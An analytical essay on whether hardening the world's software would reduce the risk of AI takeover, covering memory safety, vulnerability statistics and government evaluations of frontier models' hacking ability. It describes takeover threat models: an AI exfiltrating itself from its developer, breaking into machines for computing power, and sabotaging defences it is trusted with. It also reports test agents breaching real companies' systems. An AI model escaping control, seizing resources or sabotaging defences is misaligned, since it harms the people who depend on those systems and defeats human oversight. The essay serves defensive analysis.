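# Would Hardening the World's Software Reduce the Risk of AI Takeover?

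## What is software hardening, and what has it to do with AI takeover?

Software hardening means changing software, hardware or the way they are set up so that fewer attacks succeed and those that do achieve less. It is an old branch of computer security, and for most of its history the attackers were people. More recently, some writers on AI safety have proposed it as a defence against AI takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains lasting control over human institutions against people's will. *Patching all security relevant open source software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one version of the plan, in which AI companies would use their own AI systems to fix every flaw they can find in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs. The post says the plan would probably do more good than harm, but that there are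 glaring problems in carrying it out.

Much of what an AI system would need in order to take power (processing capacity, money, control of machinery) is reached through other computers. If it has to break into them, hardening their software makes a takeover harder. But people might give it access because it is useful or because it persuades them to, and then hardening hardly matters.

Another forum post, *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?*, by a computer scientist from outside AI, asks how much safer the world would be if important software had almost no security flaws left and most old software had caught up, including the software on chips in household devices. A commenter with some 25 years of hands-on security work was doubtful. The commenter thought hardening would have to be nearly perfect, because an AI with internet access would target whatever nobody had hardened. The work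 would also have to be finished before such an AI appeared, the commenter thought, though it surely couldn't hurt.

### The basic terms

Some blocks of flats have parcel lockers in the lobby. When a courier puts a parcel in a locker, the system texts the resident a code that opens it. If the manufacturer forgot to make the codes expire, someone who collected a parcel last week could use their old code to open the same locker and find a neighbour's parcel inside.

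A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, such as a door lock that keeps accepting old codes. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, such as opening the door with last week's code. The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* for a security course uses "exploit" only for attacks that succeed in compromising something protected. If thieves are already using old codes before the manufacturer has a fix, the flaw is a zero-day.

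A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes points where an attacker could pull data out. For the lockers, the attack surface includes the keypad, the text-message service, the courier's app and the maintenance panel. On a broad reading, it also includes a helpline employee who will read out a code to a caller who sounds upset.

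Hardening the lockers could mean making codes expire, removing an app feature that nobody uses, or wiring each door separately so that one failure exposes only one parcel. Definitions differ on how much of this counts. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, cites a narrow NIST definition under which hardening must eliminate a means of attack, by patching flaws or switching off unneeded services. OpenSSF also counts steps that only lower the risk. The broad definition is the relevant one for AI takeover, because many of the proposed measures make an attack harder without ruling it out.

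The everlasting code is also an example of a logic flaw, a mistake in what a program is meant to allow. Programmers can introduce logic flaws in any language, but the choice of language largely determines whether memory errors are possible.

### Memory safety

A running program keeps its data in the computer's memory, which is like a long row of numbered lockers. Each part of the program reserves some lockers, uses them and hands them back. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use, and only while it is allowed to use it.

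In a buffer overflow, a program reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies at home and abroad, compares this to asking for item 11, or item −1, from a list of ten. If nothing blocks the request, a program that is reading gets data from some other list, and one that is writing overwrites that data.

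A use-after-free breaks the rule that a program may use a piece of memory only while that memory is allocated to it. The program gives the memory back but keeps its address. If another part of the program is then given the same memory, the first part can use the old address to read or change data that is no longer its own. Giving the same memory back twice, called a double free, can also corrupt memory.

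When triggered by accident, such errors mostly cause crashes and wrong results. But the US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) warns that an attacker who deliberately chooses the program's input can sometimes use the same error to steal data or, at worst, take control of the whole machine.

C and C++, the languages behind a great deal of basic software, permit these errors by design. They let the programmer use memory addresses directly and leave the checking to the programmer. C does not require a program to compare "item 11" with the length of the list, and it does not stop a program from using an address after giving up the memory there. Careful programmers add the checks themselves, but they have to remember every time, and CISA observes that even the most experienced developers slip. In *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, Lord, a CISA adviser,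 notes that engineers have known about the problem for over half a century and that memory-unsafe code led to a major internet outage in 1988. Microsoft and Google have each reported that memory errors make up around 70 per cent of their vulnerabilities.

Memory-safe languages have built-in checks. They usually prevent overflows with a bounds check. Before each access that might fall outside a list, the program compares the requested position with the list's length, so a request for item 11 of a ten-item list produces an error instead of returning adjacent data. These checks slow the program somewhat, but the NSA points out that C programmers who write the same checks by hand slow their programs by a similar amount.

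There are two main ways to prevent use-after-free bugs. The first, used by languages such as Java, Go and Python, is garbage collection, in which a background routine reclaims memory that the program no longer uses. Because programmers do not free memory themselves, they cannot free it too early or twice. The routine adds extra work while the program runs.

Rust, a newer language that aims at the speed of C, does without the garbage collector. Rust's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the language's official handbook, sets out three rules:

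- Every value has an owner, which is a variable (a named holder of data).
- A value has only one owner at a time.
- When the owner goes out of scope, meaning that the program leaves the stretch of code where that variable is valid, Rust frees the value's memory.

Suppose a variable called *first* holds a piece of text and the programmer assigns it to *second*. In a language without such rules, both variables might then point to the same memory, and the program might free it once as each variable ends, which is a double free. In Rust, the assignment moves the text to *second*, which now owns it. The variable *first* is no longer valid, and the program will not compile if a later line uses it. The compiler checks this before the program runs, so the check takes no time at run time. Ownership does not deal with item 11, so Rust still needs bounds checks for that.

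None of these guarantees is complete. Some tasks need direct access to memory, so safe languages usually let programmers switch the protection off for a stretch of code. Programs in safe languages also often call on older libraries written in C. NSA sees a benefit even where the protection is switched off, because reviewers know which sections to examine most closely. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for "this class of vulnerability". They don't fix other kinds of flaw, so the parcel locker would still accept last week's code even if its software were rewritten in flawless Rust.

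### Preventing, containing and repairing

Safe programming languages prevent flaws that programmers would otherwise have to patch case by case. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, proposes using AI to translate widely used open-source code into Rust, which would eliminate a whole category of error.

Containment limits what an intruder can gain from the flaws that remain in software. In sandboxing, the standard example, developers split a program into parts and restrict what each part can access. Someone who breaks into the part that displays pictures must then find a second flaw to reach anything else. CISA recommends sandboxing but warns that each sandbox makes the code more complex, that small devices can run only a limited number of them, and that researchers and attackers often find ways out.

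Hardening also includes detection and repair, which means noticing an intruder, or finding a flaw before an attacker does, and installing a fix. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* lists internet-wide scans by friendly parties, software that flags unusual behaviour, and faster delivery of security updates. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a possible future in which AI does much of this continuously, finding and fixing flaws before a program ships. Agencies advise combining several of these measures. For example, NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre, advises organisations to fix root causes and whole classes of flaw, and to plan as if someone had already broken in.

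Of the three approaches, prevention seems likely to hold up best against a capable AI. In the forum exchange about cybersecurity and AI risk, the computer scientist objected that near-perfection was too high a standard, since breaking into one application no longer gives an attacker control of the whole machine. The security veteran replied that, in most organisations, layered defences mainly delay attackers, and that the delay depends on the attacker needing as much time as a human at each layer. Layers also tend to rely on the same few mechanisms, so one serious flaw can defeat several of them. The veteran's reply seems right, but it counts against containment and detection more than against prevention, because working faster does not help an attacker find a flaw that isn't there.

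### Where a break-in could matter in a takeover

Hardening affects a takeover only at the points where the AI would have to break into a system. Published accounts suggest three such points, which differ greatly in how much software defenders would have to secure.

One is the AI escaping its developer's control. In an essay on restricting AI systems' options, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses "self-exfiltration", in which an AI gets itself out of the company that runs it. His remedies include better security for the software and hardware the AI runs on, and for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls this hardening the local environment, as opposed to the wider world. It is a comparatively small job because it covers only a few companies' systems, and the owners know where those systems are.

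An escaped AI would also need resources. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?* describes breaking into other systems as one of the main ways an early general-purpose AI would gain power. Defenders are in a much worse position here, because computing power is much the same wherever it comes from. An AI that fails to break into a bank's servers can try a school's, so the level of protection depends on the worst-maintained machines.

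The last point is disabling whatever could stop the AI or keep people alive. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a well-known scenario in which AI wipes out humanity by 2030. It argues that defences against such an attack could work, but only if the leading AI cannot hack every other country's defences and shut them off at once. Replying for the AI 2027 team, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) argues that an AI which people already trust could sabotage the defences itself. The Center for AI Safety's essay holds that electricity, water and communications all depend on vulnerable systems, and that the rarity of failures owes more to attackers' restraint than to good security.

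*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* draws a related distinction between stopping an AI at its source and stopping it when it tries to do harm. It argues that the second approach has a large advantage because it would work regardless of who built the AI or what they wanted from it, whereas guarding one laboratory well does nothing about an AI that someone else has released.

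### What "meaningfully reduce" could mean

The most obvious meaning is a lower probability of takeover. That probability is the chance that an AI makes an attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

*Option control*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, describes the ideal as a world in which no option open to the AI has more than a trivial chance of success. What the AI wants would then not matter for this purpose. Many people in the field think this is unattainable against a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Carlsmith's later essay adds that partly restricting the AI's options can still help, because worse odds can also change its incentives. Buterin similarly argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. So hardening could lower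 both factors, provided the AI weighs its chances and has something to lose.

How far the second factor falls depends on whether the attacker can switch to another route when one is closed (substitution). In an invented example, an AI could succeed with probability 0.30 by breaking into computers or 0.25 by deceiving people, and it picks the better route. Perfect software would then lower its chance of success only from 0.30 to 0.25. But if every workable plan includes a break-in at some stage, perfect software would lower that chance to zero. Much of the disagreement about hardening is about which case is closer to the truth.

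Reducing the risk could also mean delaying a takeover. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" the actions of even a superintelligent AI, though they do not promise perfect defence. Each layer would use up some of the AI's time, computing power or energy and make it more likely that someone notices, giving people a chance to respond. The delay and warning reduce the risk only to the extent that people act on them.

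Finally, hardening might leave the probability of an attack unchanged but make the attack smaller, so that people survive it. Buterin thinks that achieving much less than outright victory would still be valuable. But people could survive an attack and still lose their freedom. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* sketches an AI that kills one per cent of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission, which would still be a takeover. A smaller attack would therefore count as a reduction in takeover risk only if governments, power grids and communications stayed under human control afterwards.

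## How well can AI break into computer systems today?

How much hardening the world needs depends on how capable the attacker is. The most thorough public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models before and after release. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden marker. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic had just announced, succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

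Each exercise tests only one skill, though, and a real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to work through alone, planning ahead and recovering from failures.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's first range of this kind, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage), and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that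 limit.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

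A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished one of the ranges, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

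AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time. The range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it left none in Zero Energy because it wanted to learn whether a model could discover a way in that nobody had planted.

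Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, as AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
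| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions. AISI found that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Some news coverage's comparison of the five-hour attack with the five months of preparation doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed, because the five months were spent building the network.

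Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to have succeeded in all of them by luck. If its true success rate on the Zero Energy network were below about 78 per cent, the chance of twelve successes in twelve runs would be less than 5 per cent. The model might still do worse against a network with a different design.

The low cost matters most for an escaped AI looking for computing power, because it can choose among targets. A million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on networks of this kind at $168 each. Many might fail in practice, but the AI would need only some to work.

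Zero Energy took many standard defensive measures, including an expert review of its security design, but they did not keep either Astra model out. AISI did not set out to test whether software rewritten to remove whole classes of flaw would have been harder to break into.

### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result measures what the models can do. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help, though it is uncertain how much less. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can still keep trying after a refusal.

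Refusals also vary with how a company sets up a model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, a US consultancy, in which one model declined a task because it had no credentials. A related model tuned for security work carried out the same task.

The missing safeguards weaken the result much less as evidence about takeover than as evidence about crime. Refusals are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they would probably do little to restrain a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims. Outside monitoring might still catch such an AI.

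The lack of active defenders is a bigger gap. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching, so AISI could not establish whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. A typical run took 15 hours, which would have given an alert team some chance to notice an intruder and shut it out. That chance matters a lot when an AI is trying to escape from its developer, whose staff have strong reasons to watch it, but less on machines that nobody monitors.

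A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The runs therefore do not show that either model could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and from outside separately in the next version of the range. In some takeover scenarios, starting with internal access would be realistic, because a company that uses an AI agent on its own systems has already given it that access.

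Other conditions made the task harder for the models, or could have made it either harder or easier. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in, and nobody to deceive. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its results show.

AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

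### Finding flaws in real software

A company network invented for a test may differ from real ones in ways nobody has noticed. The security company Irregular partly avoids this problem by testing models on real software and hardware. The challenges in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* required models to find previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, elite. The difficulty labels are probably rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

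Older flaws seem easier for the models to exploit than recent ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, a perfect score on a well-known test is a poor guide to how a model would do against fully updated software.

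Booz Allen's tests produced the least impressive result. The models scored near the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, The Next Web reports. One likely reason this result seems so at odds with Zero Energy is that Booz Allen's models had to find one particular flaw in a large body of code, whereas the Astra models could use any weakness that got them further into the network. Real intruders are usually in the same position as the Astra models, since they rarely care which flaw lets them in.

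### What has happened outside the tests

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had breached another company, Hugging Face, during testing (also noted in The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The companies were testing hacking ability, so these were not attempts at takeover.

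If criminals and governments were using AI for large-scale attacks, the statistics on exploited vulnerabilities might show it. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited vulnerabilities than CISA does. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used this list to check whether attackers had exploited flaws that people found with the help of AI. Of the 1,061 such flaws in two datasets, VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026.

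Much of the alarm about AI hacking came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to find software flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. Garrity traced 126 of them to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and only one of those was confirmed to have been exploited in real attacks.

Exploitation grew more slowly than discovery. Published vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, while those newly known to be exploited rose by 10 per cent, to 495. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication; Garrity's comparable figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its effect is real but modest.

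That may be right about discovery, but the 1.3 per cent is the share of AI-found flaws that some attacker, human or machine, went on to use. It doesn't measure how well AI attacks. It excludes break-ins where an AI uses a stolen password or an old flaw that a person found. It also excludes flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept to themselves, such as the AI-built zero-day that Google found in May 2026. A low figure can even mean that AI is helping defenders, because attackers may never get to use a flaw that a software maker finds and fixes first.

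Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which flaws are discovered and exploited, as well as the types of flaw that people find. Monthly disclosures had doubled in 2026, and half of the AI-discovered flaws could lead to remote code execution, as Markovic reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Remote code execution lets someone elsewhere run programs of their choice on the machine, which is often what an intruder most wants. AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow it, according to Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026).

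Google's finding is compatible with Garrity's, because Google classified flaws by what they would let an attacker do, while Garrity counted the flaws that attackers had used. It is less clear that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws, since the people who run these searches decide where to point the AI and may well start with the most serious kinds.

### Why attack figures lag behind test results

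Most attackers do not have the models that do best in the tests. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI reserves the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security users and monitors how they use it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers the NCSC has observed use cheap open models, which anyone can download, or buy access from illegal resellers. The companies' restrictions keep the strongest abilities from attackers only until open models catch up.

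Many AI-found flaws were also published too recently to tell whether attackers would exploit them. Project Glasswing began in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so they were running for only part of the half-year that Garrity studied. For vulnerabilities that VulnCheck listed as exploited in that period, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. A flaw published on 1 May was only 60 days old at the end of June.

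Reports from the autumn suggest that the gap between discovery and exploitation is starting to close. In late September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of patches. On 3 November the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with discovery (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. After the Zero Energy result, it also warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for all organisations.

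Investigators probably miss some of AI's involvement. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 found AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. But the traces of a break-in often don't show whether a person or a program chose each step, so 8 per cent is best treated as a minimum. VulnCheck's figures have a similar weakness. A flaw counts as AI-found only if someone attributes it to AI, and attackers have good reason not to reveal how they found theirs. The flaws that attackers are most likely to use are therefore the most likely to be missing from the count of 1,061.

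Attackers' habits may matter as much as any of this. They already have methods that work, and most attackers don't need original security research. One third of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck counted in the half-year were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited no new weaknesses. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence firm, likewise found that AI mostly added to established methods of attack in the first half of the year. In malicious software, AI handled separate tasks and rarely ran whole operations by itself.

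The steady figure of about 200 early exploitations suggests that attackers run out of time or interest before they run out of flaws. If that is right, the number could rise quickly once AI does more of the attackers' work. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts roughly this for human attackers, with AI making them faster and more efficient while their goals stay much the same. An AI trying to take power would have different goals and no shortage of labour, so what criminals do now is weak evidence of what it would do. AISI's tests are more informative about that case, although they don't show how the same models would fare against people trying to stop them.

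## What share of exploitable flaws comes from memory-unsafe code?

Published figures range from about 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent, mainly because people have counted different things. Some counted serious flaws in one large program, others counted flaws that attackers had used, and others counted flaws with a published exploit. The share matters because it limits what memory safety can achieve. If memory errors make up a fifth of the flaws open to an attacker, rewriting every program in a memory-safe language would still leave the other four-fifths.

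### Flaws in large C and C++ programs

The best-known figures come from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's security response centre has assessed every vulnerability reported to it since 2004. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) attributes around 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the centre catalogues each year to memory errors, most of which developers had introduced by accident in C and C++ code. By then the share had been about the same for 12 years, according to Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety*.

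Google's figure comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 bugs since 2015 that affected the released browser and that the project rated high or critical in severity. Around 70 per cent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. They were spread evenly across the code, so the project could not have removed most of them by rewriting one small part. In an analysis that Lord cites, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that 32 of 34 serious bugs (94 per cent) were memory errors.

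These figures are good evidence about browsers and operating systems, which are written largely in C and C++, but weak evidence about software in general. A bank's website written in Java, for example, would have very few memory errors in its own code, even if it had many other flaws.

The way people search for flaws may also push the share up. Fuzzing, a common method, feeds a program huge amounts of odd input and looks for crashes. Memory errors often cause crashes, whereas a program that lets the wrong person log in keeps running normally. The Microsoft and Chrome figures are also more than six years old, and the share in Android, Google's phone operating system, has fallen substantially since Google began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages.

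### Flaws that attackers use

The zero-days that attackers used in 2021 were a similar mix to flaws in general, although attackers need only a few flaws and so could have used a quite different mix. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-day attacks, knew of 58 zero-days that year. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) classed 39 of them, or 67 per cent, as memory corruption, including 13 of the 14 in Chromium. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) had reported that the vast majority of zero-days detected in 2020 were also memory corruption.

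The resemblance to the Microsoft and Chrome figures is unsurprising, because at least 41 of the 58 zero-days were in browsers, Windows, iOS or macOS. The list also includes only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. The total had more than doubled from 25 in 2020, which Stone attributed mainly to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 would probably have been missing if Apple and Google's Android team had not recently started disclosing which fixed flaws had been used in attacks.

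By 2025 the share had roughly halved. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days that year, roughly 35 per cent of them memory errors. That is about 32 flaws, not many fewer than the 39 in 2021, while the number of other zero-days rose from 19 to about 58. Different Google teams made the two counts, so the comparison is rough, but the share seems to have fallen mostly because attackers used more flaws of other kinds.

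Many of those other flaws were in products sold to businesses, which accounted for 48 per cent of the 2025 zero-days. About half of the zero-days in business products were in security and networking equipment. Charrier and colleagues often found injection flaws in this equipment, which let an outsider disguise commands as ordinary input, and faulty permission checks. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the year's zero-days, which suggests that browser hardening is working, though the team thinks attackers have also become better at hiding.

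Most attacks do not use zero-days. To see what attackers use more generally, Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3 
examined flaws from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in *Rust Won't Save Us* (2024). CISA had added 212 since the start of 2023, and he looked at the 41 with a critical severity score. Memory errors accounted for 20 per cent of the 41. Nearly half came from developers leaving a dangerous function open to anyone who could reach the program, with no apparent attempt to restrict it. Nearly another 20 per cent came from web software whose access restrictions attackers could get around.

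The number of memory errors in Hanley's set understates how serious they are, because attackers had used three-quarters of them as zero-days, before any user could have installed a fix.

Twenty per cent of 41 is about eight flaws. If the 41 were a random sample from a longer period, the true share could plausibly be from 10 to 34 per cent. Leaving out less severe flaws may have lowered the measured share. Memory errors in operating systems often get a lower severity score because an attacker needs some access to the machine before using them. Hanley acknowledges that attackers can combine less severe flaws with critical results.

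A larger study found memory errors closer to the top. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, analysed 182 KEVs from June 2024 to June 2025 in its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*. It ranked the types of weakness by how common and how severe they were. Injection flaws took first, seventh and tenth place, and memory-safety flaws took second, third and ninth.

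MITRE's ranking of KEVs does not give the share caused by memory errors, but it can be compared with MITRE's ranking of all published vulnerabilities. Use-after-free, a memory error, was seventh on the general list and second among KEVs. Cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web pages, fell from first to tenth. So attackers seem to favour memory errors more than their frequency alone would suggest. MITRE warns that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others, which could account for part of the difference.

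CISA's review of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, published in August 2026, is harder to interpret. Its announcement, in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, lists poor input validation and memory errors as attackers' most reliable ways to break in. But *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) lists six weaknesses that the review identifies as the main causes of real break-ins, and none is a memory error.

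Overlapping labels may explain some of this. A program that accepts a request for item 11 of a ten-item list has both failed to check its input and made a memory error. If an analyst files the flaw under input validation, the most frequent label on the KEV list, it isn't counted as a memory-safety flaw. CISA warns that many exploited flaws fall into several categories, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

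The KEV list is also far from complete. Gale points out that CISA added 245 entries in 2025, while VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities. If CISA is more likely to hear about attacks on some products than on others, every share based on its list will be skewed towards those products. More recent entries do not suggest a return to 70 per cent. Among the 75 that CISA added from April to June 2026, the security vendor SecPod highlighted injection flaws and failures in login checks and file handling.

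### Flaws that AI finds

AI is now changing the mix of known flaws. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compared 186 vulnerabilities whose discovery was publicly credited to AI with all 40,323 published so far in 2026. Memory corruption made up 50.1 per cent of the weaknesses in the AI-discovered group and 18.4 per cent overall. Among the 1,654 vulnerabilities that Verma called weaponised, it made up 9.8 per cent.

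This count comes from the security vendor Securin, and its figures are inconsistent. The same article later gives the three shares as 57.7, 19.0 and 9.5 per cent. Both sets show the same pattern, but the data are not precise enough to justify the decimal places.

"Weaponised" here means that someone has published an exploit, whether or not an attacker has used it. That probably explains why Verma found memory errors to be rarer among weaponised flaws than among flaws in general, while MITRE's ranking of KEVs suggests they are more common among exploited flaws. Exploits for simple web flaws are easy to write and share. A working exploit for a memory error in a phone or browser can take far more effort, and anyone who has one has good reason to keep it private. The 9.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers use.

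The 50.1 per cent figure partly reflects where people pointed the AI, as does Google's finding that AI-discovered flaws are unusually dangerous. Many searches have covered old, widely used C and C++ code, where memory errors are common. Memory errors can also crash the program, which gives an AI system a clear sign that it has found something, whereas recognising a logic flaw may require knowing what the program was supposed to do. So although the figure shows that AI can find memory errors in large numbers, it doesn't show that they make up half of all the flaws an AI could find.

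The table puts the counts side by side.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Memory-safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 12 years to 2019 | vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | about 70% |
| Chromium | from 2015 to 2020 | 912 serious bugs in Chrome | about 70% |
| Stone | 2021 | 58 detected zero-days | 67% |
| Charrier and colleagues | 2025 | 90 detected zero-days | about 35% |
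| Hanley | January 2023 to January 2024 | 41 critical KEVs | 20% |
| MITRE | June 2024 to June 2025 | 182 KEVs | 3 of the top 10 weakness types |
| Verma | 2026, to July | 40,323 published vulnerabilities | 18.4% |
| Verma | 2026, to July | 1,654 with a public exploit | 9.8% |
| Verma | 2026, to July | 186 credited to AI | 50.1% |

### How many break-ins start with a memory error?

These figures are all shares of flaws. The share of break-ins due to memory-unsafe code would better show how much memory safety would help, but nobody seems to have measured it directly. We can make a rough estimate using data from the US telecoms company Verizon, which collects reports of security incidents from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers.

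Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which someone obtained data they had no right to see. In 31 per cent of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Misuse of login details, previously the most common, fell to 13 per cent. Security Point Break (2026) explains that part of this fall is due to a change of method, because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story.

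Multiplying the 31 per cent by the memory-safety share of exploited flaws gives an estimate of the share of breaches that began with a memory error:

share of breaches = 0.31 × memory-safety share of exploited flaws

- With Hanley's 20 per cent, the result is 0.31 × 0.20 = 0.062, or about 6 per cent of breaches.
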